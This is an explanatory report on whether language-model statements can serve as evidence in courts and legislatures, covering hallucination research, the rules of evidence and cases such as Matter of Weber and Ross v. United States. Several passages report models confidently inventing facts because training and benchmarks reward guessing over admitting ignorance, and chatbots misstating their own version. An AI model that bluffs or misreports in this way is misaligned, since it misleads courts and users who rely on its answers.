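# When a Language Model's Statement Should Count as Evidence in Courts and Legislatures

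## What a language model's statement is, and what it means to count as evidence

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that answers a written request by choosing, piece by piece, words that are likely to come next. People use language models to draft letters and summarise documents, and some now present a model's answer to a judge, jury or legislative committee as a reason to believe something. This report calls an assertion presented in this way the model's statement. Asking whether the statement counts as evidence means asking whether the judge, jury or committee may consider it at all and, if so, how much weight they should give it.

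Two invented cases illustrate the question. In the first, a crane hook breaks, a load falls, and the crane's owner sues the firm that serviced the crane. The owner's lawyer gives a language model the maintenance records and photographs of the broken hook, and asks why the hook failed. The model's answer is that the hook broke from corrosion, "90% confident", and the lawyer wants the jury to see that answer. In the second, a member of a legislative committee considering a minimum-wage bill cites a model's answer that a $20 minimum wage would cut teenage employment by 4%.

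So far, courts have mostly encountered language models through faulty filings. BJCL's *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, a post on a law journal's blog, describes the typical episode, in which a party files a brief citing a case that turns out not to exist. Judges reprimand or sanction the people responsible, since whoever files a brief answers for the law in it. The crane owner's lawyer instead tells the court openly that a model produced the answer and asks the jury to believe it.

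### How a model produces an answer

Developers build a language model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to similar text. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), written for American judges, explains that the model represents common parts of words as numbers, called embeddings, and that a component called attention helps it predict which parts will best complete a phrase, and eventually a sentence. The model learns how people write, and because much of what people write is true, it also reproduces many facts, but nobody has checked them one by one.

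Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. People or other programs rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those rated highly.

When someone uses the model, two pieces of text influence its answer: the prompt, which is whatever the user types or attaches, and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company that operates the product. The user often never sees the system prompt. In the crane example, a lawyer who asks "why did this fail?" may get a different answer from one who asks the model to confirm that rust was to blame. The model may have given the 90% figure only because the system prompt requires a percentage with every answer.

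A model's answer also depends partly on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. The same question can therefore get different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A lawyer with one printout of the crane answer has only one sample, and cannot tell from the printout alone what other samples would have been.

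Many products also search the web or a set of documents, and add what they find to the prompt before the model writes. This helps because a reader can open the source and check the statement against it. The search does not change how the model composes the sentence, and Kalai and colleagues point out that their account of error also covers models with search. The sentence about the 4% in the committee room would read the same whether the figure came from a published study that the product retrieved that morning or from a blend of everything in the training text that resembled the question.

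### Why a fluent answer can be false

Some of a language model's errors are copied from its training text. But Kalai and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that pretraining would produce false answers even if every sentence in that text were true.

Their argument compares two tasks, writing a valid answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. Any model that can do the first can serve as a judge for the second: take the probability it gives to a candidate answer, and call the answer valid if that probability is above a threshold. Now test this judge on a mixture, half of it valid answers and half random wrong ones. If it often mistakes one for the other, the model must also write wrong answers at a corresponding rate. In simplified form:

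error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, is small when the model is well calibrated, which means roughly that its confidence matches its accuracy. The middle term is small when there are many possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term lowers the bound only slightly.

Birthdays are the worst case because no pattern connects a person to a date, so a model can learn a birthday only if it appears often enough in the training text, as Einstein's does. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the analysis predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

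The cause of a hook's failure is a different sort of fact. It appears nowhere in the training text, but a model can draw on patterns, such as how corroded steel usually looks. The danger here is that the model is bad at the particular task. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same developer that works through intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Newer models are far more capable than either, but error rates still depend on the model and the kind of task. A general finding that language models are reliable, or that they make things up, therefore doesn't help a court judge a model's statement about the hook.

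Post-training removes some common misconceptions, but it may not remove the guessing, because the tests that developers use to compare models mostly reward it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* points on average, which is never worse than the zero for "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess then scores *p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With the threshold at 90%, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. This scoring rule is much closer to what a court would want from anyone who says "90%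 confident".

Human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training on their ratings can also reward a model for confidently inventing facts (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

Researchers disagree about whether these errors can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of false output across all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model without such errors is easy to build by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Xu's group counts any departure from the true answer as a failure, while Kalai's group accepts an admission of ignorance as valid. Kalai's approach is surely better for a court, since a witness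 who admits ignorance misleads nobody. Research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also offers some ground for optimism, as it found that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The 90% on the crane answer may therefore mean something, but only testing can show whether it does.

### Relevance, admissibility and weight

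The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) is the current official print of the written code that American federal courts follow. Evidence must first be relevant, and this requirement is easy to meet. Under Rule 401, an item is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. If a model outputs "corrosion" even somewhat more often when corrosion is the cause than when it is not, its answer about the hook is relevant.

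Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule or law excludes it. Rule 403, for example, lets the judge exclude evidence when a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. A precise-looking percentage from a machine is clearly open to that objection.

Lawyers distinguish admissibility from weight. Admissibility is whether the fact-finder (the jury, or a judge sitting without one) may consider an item at all. Weight is how much the item should count once the fact-finder has it. The judge decides admissibility under Rule 104(a), and the parties can still challenge the item's weight before the jury. A judge could admit the crane answer, and the jury could still give it no weight after hearing that the same model gave overloading as the cause on a second try.

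Sometimes an item of evidence matters only if some further fact is true. For example, the crane answer is worthless if the photographs show a different hook. In such cases, the judge checks only that there is enough evidence for a jury to find that it was the right hook. According to the official comment that the Minnesota Legislature publishes with that state's version of the rule, the jury decides whether the further fact is true and how much weight the original item deserves.

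For most questions of admissibility, the judge must find that an item meets the requirements by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The proponent, the party offering the item, usually has to meet this standard. The Supreme Court settled this in *Bourjaily v. United States* in 1987, but the text of the general rule, Rule 104(a), does not state the standard. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had treated the admissibility requirements for expert testimony as questions of weight, and so left juries to decide what judges should have decided. A 2023 amendment added the standard to the rule on expert testimony. In May 2026 the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, voted unanimously to seek public comment on adding it to Rule 104(a) as well. For relevance, a lower standard would still apply,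 and the judge would ask only whether a jury could reasonably find the item relevant.

The verdict has its own standard. In most civil suits it is again the preponderance of the evidence, which English and Canadian lawyers call the balance of probabilities; a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant has to pass 50%, but the model's 90% does not establish that the owner has done so, because that figure is part of the statement under examination. The judge has to decide whether the way the model reached its answer is more likely than not reliable, and the jury has to decide whether corrosion is more likely than not the cause, given all the evidence, including whatever the servicing firm offers in reply.

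### Witnesses and the judge as gatekeeper

Most evidence reaches a trial through witnesses, and the federal rules recognise two kinds. A lay witness must have personal knowledge of the matter, and may offer an opinion only if it rests on what the witness perceived and needs no specialised knowledge. For example, a crane operator can say that a hook looked rusty. An expert witness may draw on training or experience to give an opinion about events the expert never saw, as when a metallurgist says that rust caused the hook to break. Both must first swear or affirm that they will tell the truth, and both face questions from the other side.

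The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) traces how judges became responsible for assessing experts' methods themselves. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded the results of a polygraph, a supposed lie detector, because the method had not gained general acceptance among scientists. For decades afterwards, judges could mostly rely on whether experts in the relevant field accepted a method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made the trial judge a gatekeeper who must personally find the expert's method reliable before the jury hears the opinion. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would force judges to become "amateur scientists". His objection has some force when the method is a language model, because even its developers cannot fully trace how it reached a given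 answer.

A model fits neither description of a witness. It did not see the hook break, and it cannot take a binding oath. But its output reads very much like the metallurgist's opinion. Furman reports the committee's view that AI output raises reliability concerns similar to those about experts, which is why so much of the legal argument is about Rule 702, the federal test for expert testimony. There is a separate dispute over whether hearsay law, which restricts second-hand assertions by people, applies to machines at all.

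### Legislatures

None of these filters applies in a legislative committee. The federal rules apply to proceedings in United States courts, under their first provision, and a legislature has no general rule of admissibility. A member may cite an economist's study, a letter from a restaurant owner or the output of a language model, and nobody rules on whether colleagues may hear it. Members and witnesses must therefore judge for themselves what they can responsibly cite.

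The facts at issue also differ in kind. A hook broke once, for a reason that metallurgists can investigate. The 4% is a forecast about many people under a law that does not yet exist, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the place, the period and the basis for comparison. Lawyers would call it a legislative fact, which is a general fact that bears on making law rather than a particular fact of one dispute. Even in court, the rule on judicial notice, which lets a judge accept a fact without proof, does not cover legislative facts.

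In June 2026, the Committee on House Administration held a hearing, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), on the agency that prepares research for members of Congress.

Anyone who has to rule on the crane answer, or decide whether to repeat the wage figure, should first establish what the statement is supposed to prove. The next questions are which model produced it, under what instructions, and whether the model produces it again. A court must then decide whether hearsay law applies and whether the statement passes the test of reliability, with or without a human expert. That test involves measuring whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether deception, flattery or outside influence has distorted the answer. The other side can then challenge the statement, and jurors decide what to make of it. In a legislature, the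 remaining questions are how machine-written statements get into the proceedings and when a model's answer is fit to cite in debate.

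## What the statement is offered to prove

The crane owner's lawyer offers the model's answer to prove that the hook corroded. The answer could also be useful evidence even if it were false. Suppose a manager at the servicing firm had given the model the same records a month before the accident, read the same answer and left the hook in place. The owner could then offer the answer to prove that the manager had read a warning, which would be true even if the hook broke from overloading.

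A judge needs to know what an AI statement is offered to prove before choosing which rule to apply. People have brought AI output into court to prove that a program produced certain words, to present a person's words with a generated face or voice, to show what ordinary people mean or know, and to prove a disputed fact.

### Proof that the words were said

When a lawsuit is about a chatbot's behaviour, the chat log is a record of the event in dispute. If a chatbot told a crane operator that the crane could safely lift twice its rated load, an injured worker's lawyer would offer the log as evidence because the advice was wrong. The lawyer would have to show that the log is genuine and complete and that the company is liable for its chatbot's words, but not that the model is a reliable engineer.

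Sometimes the user's half of the conversation matters more than the model's. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that a warning to police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT could have prevented the shooting, as Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) mentions in passing. The chat logs in such a case would bear on what the company knew or could have known, whether or not ChatGPT's replies were true.

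Jurors may use the words for more than their permitted purpose. A jury that sees the manager's printout as proof of a warning may also take it as proof of corrosion. Under Rule 105 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge must tell the jury which use is allowed if a party asks, but jurors may not be able to follow that instruction.

### A voice for human words

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter, and at the sentencing hearing in 2025 Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother forgave his killer. Wales wrote the script herself, according to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), and software supplied the likeness. The judge said that he loved the video and that the forgiveness felt genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas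 to ten and a half years, more than the prosecutors had asked for.

Maura Grossman, who studies AI in litigation at the University of Waterloo, saw no major legal or ethical problem with the video at the time. She told NPR (*After an Arizona man was shot*, 2025) that its impact was limited because a judge watched it rather than a jury, and because nobody had submitted it as evidence in the strict sense.

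On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new hearing (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*). Horcasitas had not objected when Wales played the video, so he could win only by showing fundamental error, which is harder to establish than an ordinary mistake. The court allowed the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented his sister's imagined words as his own.

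The State and the family reasonably argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales, as Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports. The State added that she knew her brother well and that the script fitted a statement he had written himself. But the judges thought the video's lifelike form removed the distinction between what a family believes and what the dead man would have said. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. They compared the video with photographs from an earlier case, which came close to the limit of what was allowed but recorded a real event, a murdered police officer's children visiting his grave.

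Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same script aloud at the new hearing. The same judge may therefore hear her words again, this time plainly as her own. The objection was to the attribution, and it could also arise in the crane case if a party played an animation of the breaking hook with a synthetic voice reading a metallurgist's report. The animation would be about as trustworthy as the report, provided the jury knew whose opinion it was hearing. But if a language model had written the script, there would be no metallurgist's opinion to rely on, and the court would again have to ask whether to believe the model. The Pelkey ruling doesn't help much there, since a human chose every word.

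### What ordinary people mean by a word

Judges often must decide how an ordinary reader would understand a word in a statute or contract. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of whether a park's ban on "vehicles" covers an ambulance. American courts generally treat the interpretation of a statute as a question of law, so a judge may consult a dictionary without a witness to vouch for it. A judge who consults ChatGPT for the same purpose also avoids the rules of evidence, and at least one federal appeals judge has argued that others should consider using it this way.

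Judge Kevin Newsom made the suggestion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* in 2024. A landscaper had dug a pit, built a retaining wall and installed a trampoline level with the ground. After someone was injured, he and his insurer disputed whether his coverage for "landscaping" applied. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* explains that the insurer won because he had denied, in his application, that he built recreational or playground equipment. Newsom agreed with the result, which did not depend on a chatbot, but wrote separately about asking ChatGPT and Google's Bard what "landscaping" means. He proposed only that models might supply "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and the other usual tools. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes that proposal approvingly.

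Newsom went further three months later, in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier across a counter. The robbery lasted about a minute, and nothing in the record indicated that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines increase the penalty if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court that its earlier decisions required the increase, because they applied it whenever a robber left the victim no alternative but to comply. Rosenbaum and Newsom both thought those decisions were wrong.

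Rosenbaum looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately and concluded that the restraint must act on the body. Newsom agreed, but pointed out that this method does not always work, since "white noise" is not noise that is white. No reputable dictionary he knew of defined "physically restrained" as a phrase. A language model, however, routinely processes phrases in context, and can distinguish "passed out" in a sentence about a teacher handing out homework from "passed out" in one about a teacher losing consciousness.

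The argument for consulting a model is that ordinary meaning depends on how people use words, and a model must learn that usage to predict the next word well. Its definition should therefore summarise common usage. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* lists the advantages supporters see: a reading closer to the majority's than a judge's intuition would be, less freedom for judges to pick whichever dictionary suits them, and low cost.

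Newsom ran a small test of the idea. He had asked Anthropic's Claude the same question twice and got slightly different answers, which worried him because a printed dictionary gives the same definition each time. So on 9 August 2024 he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", ten times each, in a new chat every time. The wording varied, but all thirty answers centred on physical force or some tangible device. Newsom came to find the variation reassuring. He argued that people in the street would also word their answers differently around a common core, and that this core is the ordinary meaning.

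### Does a model's answer track common usage?

The comparison with people in the street is weaker than it looks. How much a model's answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks a word other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero the answers should be nearly identical, though the public would disagree as much as before. Newsom's thirty answers also came from three programs, and asking the same program again does not add a speaker, so the spread among the answers cannot measure disagreement among speakers.

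The model's answers may also not reflect how English speakers in general use a phrase. Nobody selected the training text as a fair sample of those speakers, and post-training then pushed the answers towards what raters liked. Newsom printed the answers in an appendix to *Deleon*, and six of ChatGPT's ten mention legal, security, police or medical settings. This isn't proof, but it is what one would expect if the model drew heavily on professional writing about handcuffs and hospital straps. People who don't read such writing might use the phrase differently.

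The common core of the models' definitions may not cover the disputed case. Everyone agrees that handcuffs physically restrain a person, but the argument in *Deleon* was about a gun pointed across a counter, and the models' answers are less consistent on that. Several of Claude's definitions include blocking someone's path, which requires no contact. But when Newsom's law clerk put the question to an OpenAI model with the temperature at zero, the definition contrasted physical measures with verbal commands and psychological tactics, which is closer to Newsom's reading. Newsom acknowledged that some researchers instead give a model the facts and ask whether anyone was physically restrained. That question is more relevant to the case, but the answer is the model's opinion on how the case should come out rather than a report of usage.

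A better test is to compare people's and models' answers to the same questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to questions of legal interpretation with an existing set of human answers to similar questions. The models' answers were "at best moderately correlated" with people's, and the paper concluded that this was not good enough for the courtroom.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect upward one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would call moderate, therefore accounts for only 25% of the variation in people's answers.

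Even a perfect correlation would not show how often a model identifies the majority's view correctly, which a court needs to know, particularly in the close cases that people litigate. Suppose a model estimates the percentage of people who would apply a word to each of several borderline cases, and its estimates are always 30 points too high. The correlation would be 1, but where 40% of people would call something a vehicle, the model would estimate 70%, and a judge relying on it would mistake the minority's view for the majority's.

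Defenders of the practice reply that a judge without a model doesn't have a perfect survey either, only a dictionary and personal intuition, and that a moderate correlation for models does not show that dictionaries do better. Newsom says he does not expect scientific certainty and would keep all the traditional tools. The reply is fair, but it leaves open what a judge should do with the model's answer. An answer that agrees with the dictionary, as in *Deleon*, adds little. If the two disagree, the judge needs a reason to prefer one, and only a comparison with how people understand the words can supply it.

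Surveying a few hundred speakers of American English is realistic, even though, as Newsom observes, asking every speaker is not. Parties to trademark disputes already commission surveys of what consumers understand. When a lot of money or a prison term depends on a phrase, a survey seems a much better use of time than querying a language model again.

Current models may predict survey answers better than the free versions Newsom used in 2024. But a model that reasons like an excellent lawyer could be worse at representing readers who aren't lawyers. Current models may also have been trained on *Deleon*, since court opinions are public, so if a later judge asked one about "physically restrained", its answer could repeat Newsom's view.

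### What everyone knows, and what a judge looks up alone

Unlike ordinary meaning, common knowledge concerns facts. Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car in Washington for over an hour on a 98-degree day (37°C), with the windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although the prosecution had not proved how hot the car became and an animal control officer testified that the dog looked fine after firefighters got it out. On appeal, the government argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions.

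In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the three appeal judges, Shanker, Howard and Deahl, each wrote an opinion that discussed ChatGPT. Shanker and Howard voted to reverse the conviction because common sense could not replace missing evidence. Deahl dissented, and checked his own sense of what is common knowledge by asking ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car in the heat described in the case was harmful. It answered that this was very harmful, and his three law clerks each got an unequivocal yes to the same question. He then asked about an older case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at roughly 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT answered that it depended on the dog's health, its coat and other factors. Both answers matched the results that Deahl thought right.

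Deahl argued that a statement's being true is some evidence that it is common knowledge, and that its being false is strong evidence that it is not. He did not claim that whatever ChatGPT gets right is common knowledge. He noted that it had also correctly named niobium as the forty-first element, which most people could not do.

Shanker replied by asking ChatGPT about a car from an earlier case. The court had held that a jury could not find beyond a reasonable doubt that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000, because nobody had proved its mileage or maintenance history. ChatGPT said such a car would likely have been worth $3,000 to $5,000. If its confidence were a guide to the criminal standard of proof, the earlier decision was wrong. Deahl then reworded the question to ask whether the car was worth more than $1,000 beyond a reasonable doubt. ChatGPT answered that it depended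 on condition and mileage, much as the court had held. When he reworded the hot-car question in the same way, ChatGPT still answered yes.

ChatGPT's answer about the Intrepid supported Shanker with one wording of the question and Deahl with another. Deahl's first question about the dog left out the officer's view that Cinnamon looked fine. It also left out shade, although the judges disagreed about whether a tree had shaded Ross's car. ChatGPT was answering a question about dogs in hot cars in general, but the law required proof about this dog on this occasion.

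Courts formally accept facts that everyone knows through judicial notice. Federal Rule 201 requires that the fact not be open to reasonable dispute, either because people in the court's area generally know it or because anyone can readily check it in a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. In a typical use, the trial judge in *Ross* took notice of a National Weather Service printout to establish the day's temperature. The jury must treat a noticed fact as settled in a federal civil case but may decline to do so in a criminal case.

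A language model's answer should not qualify for judicial notice by either route. A model may correctly state a fact that hardly anyone knows, as the niobium example shows, so its answer can't establish that the fact is generally known. And the accuracy of a program that gives three different birthdays for the same person can reasonably be questioned. If the answer leads the judge to an official temperature record, the judge can take notice of the record without relying on the model.

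Rule 201 also gives the parties a chance to be heard on whether the court should accept the fact. When a judge queries a model privately, the lawyers first learn of it from the decision, too late to object to the prompt's wording, try another model or call an expert. In *Ross*, Shanker and Deahl tested each other's prompts, as the parties' lawyers would have done if anyone had told them. Had Deahl been sitting alone, nobody would have raised the Dodge. The parties lack even the protection of Rule 201 when a judge asks a model what a statute means, because the rule does not cover questions of law.

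This problem predates chatbots. Shanker cited an Energy Department web page for the claim that air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than air above nearby blacktop, and inferred that Ross's car could have been at 73°F (23°C). Deahl replied that nobody has ever opened a parked car on a hot day to a gust of cool air. Shanker conceded that "adversarial testing at trial could well have debunked" his outside sources, and he did not base the decision on them. Still, the parties can look up the same web page, whereas a model may give them a different answer from the one the judge read.

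Howard, who wrote separately about AI, praised both colleagues for using ChatGPT to think harder about the case without handing it the decision. He was more worried about confidentiality, since a judge who uploads the briefs to a tool that trains on its users' data might reveal which judges will hear an appeal. His praise is deserved, and Shanker and Deahl disclosed their questions, while Newsom printed all thirty of his answers. But disclosure in a published opinion comes too late for the parties to respond before the ruling. A judge who thinks a model's answer might matter should first send them the exact prompt and every answer, and invite a response.

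### An opinion on the disputed facts

The crane answer belongs to none of these categories. The lawyer is not suing over what the model told someone, and the answer does not relay a metallurgist's statement. No one disputes what "corrosion" means. Everyone knows that rust weakens steel, but that does not show that rust broke this hook.

One way to detect a misleading label is to ask whether the statement would still help the party if it were false. The manager's printout would still help, because he read a warning and ignored it whether or not the warning was correct. A legislator could also quote the 4% wage figure to show what chatbots are telling voters, even while arguing that the figure is wrong. But a legislator who quotes it as a reason to vote against the bill needs it to be a good forecast. The crane owner's lawyer also needs the model's diagnosis to be correct, because a false one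 can't prove why the hook broke, so the lawyer has to give the court some reason to believe it.

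## Showing which model said it, and whether it says it again

Suppose the crane owner's lawyer has one printed page containing a language model's diagnosis of corrosion, with 90% confidence. Before a court can judge the diagnosis, it needs to know which program produced it, what the lawyer typed, and whether the same prompt would produce it again. In 2024, a New York court lacked most of that information because an expert who had used a chatbot could not remember his prompt.

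### The forgotten prompt

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County had to decide whether Susan Weber had mismanaged a trust for her nephew Owen. The trust owned a property in the Bahamas, which she sold in 2022. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming that the property had been sold in 2004 and the $250,000 proceeds invested in a Vanguard index fund.

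Ranson testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He could not recall what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had relied on, or explain how it arrives at an answer. He insisted that his field generally accepts such tools for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that supported this claim.

The judge, Jonathan Schopf, then used a court computer to ask Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021. He got $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's number. The same question on two more court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf accepted that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question.

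He also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. It recommended having experts verify them. Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, rightly calls this "a bit of a parlor trick". If a chatbot recommends verification whether its answer is right or wrong, the recommendation is not evidence either way.

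The variation was a weaker objection than Schopf suggested. His three figures lie within about $2,800 of each other, or 0.3%, and many valuations are less precise than that. The bigger problem was that nobody had shown any of the figures to be correct, although anyone with the fund's past returns and a spreadsheet could have checked them. We also can't learn much about Copilot from the gap between Schopf's figures and Ranson's, since the two men may have asked different questions.

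Schopf rejected Ranson's damages evidence mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, Ranson had calculated damages from a date more than three years before the trust owned the property, and had ignored the proceeds of the actual sale. Schopf also found that Weber had not breached her duty, so there were no damages to calculate. He still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should conduct a *Frye* hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. For comparison, he cited DNA software that New York's highest court had accepted after experts explained its mathematics at such a hearing.

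One county court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but disclosure is a sensible minimum. Disclosure would not have recovered Ranson's prompt, though. He would have had to save it when he typed it.

### What to record

Anyone who might later offer a model's answer as evidence should save the following at the time.

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The product, model and exact version | "ChatGPT" has referred to many models. A full name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 identifies one. |
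| The date and time of each run | The company may later change the model or the product around it. |
| The settings | Temperature, web search and the amount of reasoning can all change the answer. |
| The system prompt | It may dictate the answer's form, such as a percentage. If the company keeps it secret, the record should state that. |
| The whole conversation, with attachments | Earlier messages influence later answers. |
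| Any documents the product retrieved | A web page may have changed by the time of trial. |
| Every run, including refusals | One answer does not show what the others were. |

Consumer apps often hide the model's version and settings, and if a user asks the chatbot which version it is, the answer may be false. A developer interface, through which software sends requests directly to a model, usually lets the user choose the version and some settings. But it may omit the app's system prompt, so a test there may not reproduce what the app's users see.

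A careful party will also compute a hash of the saved files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even a comma produces a different code. If the lawyer sends the other side the hash on the day of the test, anyone can later confirm that the files haven't changed since.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would govern AI output offered without an expert. Furman reports that the draft comment on the rule would have judges consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The committee has not adopted the draft.

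### Authentication

Authentication means showing that an item is what its proponent says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support that finding, the same low standard that applies to whether the photographs show the right hook.

How much the crane owner's lawyer must show therefore depends on the lawyer's description of the page. If the lawyer calls it "the answer this model gave on 3 March to this request", the paralegal who typed the request can testify to that under Rule 901(b)(1), which covers witnesses with knowledge. (Deepfakes, which draft Rule 901(c) addresses, are a different problem, because their makers conceal where they came from.)

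Rule 901(b)(9) also lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that a process or system "produces an accurate result". Although this wording resembles a reliability test, Rule 901 sets a much lower standard of proof. A lawyer might therefore satisfy the rule with thin evidence that a model is accurate, then argue that the court has dealt with reliability.

In December 2025 the federal committee called the provision "an odd fit for an authenticity rule", Furman reports, but decided not to delete it without first studying how that would affect evidence from other machines. The draft comment on Rule 707 instead states that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough to make AI output admissible.

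Some courts have also made the opposite mistake, demanding proof of accuracy when the only question was where an item came from. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found nineteen federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the provision. The proponent had used it in only two. One court that demanded proof of accuracy relied on an earlier opinion that required proof of Google Earth's reliability to authenticate its images, when showing that they came from Google Earth should have been enough.

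Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person authenticate an electronic record with a written certificate instead of live testimony. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) uses the 2013 court-martial of Bradley (now Chelsea) Manning to show why the rule was needed. The judge would admit a saved copy of a WikiLeaks page only if the prosecution brought a records custodian from San Francisco to Maryland. Under the newer rule, an employee of an AI company could certify from its logs that a particular model gave a particular answer.

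The certificate would not make the answer true, because a log can accurately record a wrong diagnosis. The same article discusses Facebook chats, where a certificate can establish that Facebook accurately recorded the messages, but other objections to their content remain. The official comment on Rule 902(13), which Furman quotes, preserves the opponent's right to object that the information is unreliable.

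### Why the same question gets different answers

Sampling is the most familiar cause of variation, but answers often differ even with the temperature at zero.

The remaining variation comes partly from rounding. A calculator that keeps four digits rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 1000, it rounds the result to 1001. Computer chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still slightly change the total. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, such a change can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

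In September 2025, Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines concluded on its research blog, *Connectionism*, that a language model's answers vary because the load on the server varies (quoted in Willison 2025). A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers for each request. The answer a lawyer gets may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had attributed the variation to processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order.

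Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of this work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Every run matched once the calculations were redesigned so that batch size did not affect the output. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%, which helps explain why a commercial service might not offer it. An expert who runs an open model on a private machine can avoid the problem and keep the same model for as long as the case lasts.

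The wording of the question can also change the answer. A model may answer "Did corrosion or overloading break the hook?" differently from "Did overloading or corrosion break the hook?", since some models favour an option because of its place in the list. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that neither a low temperature nor retrieved documents guarantee the same answer to two prompts with the same meaning.

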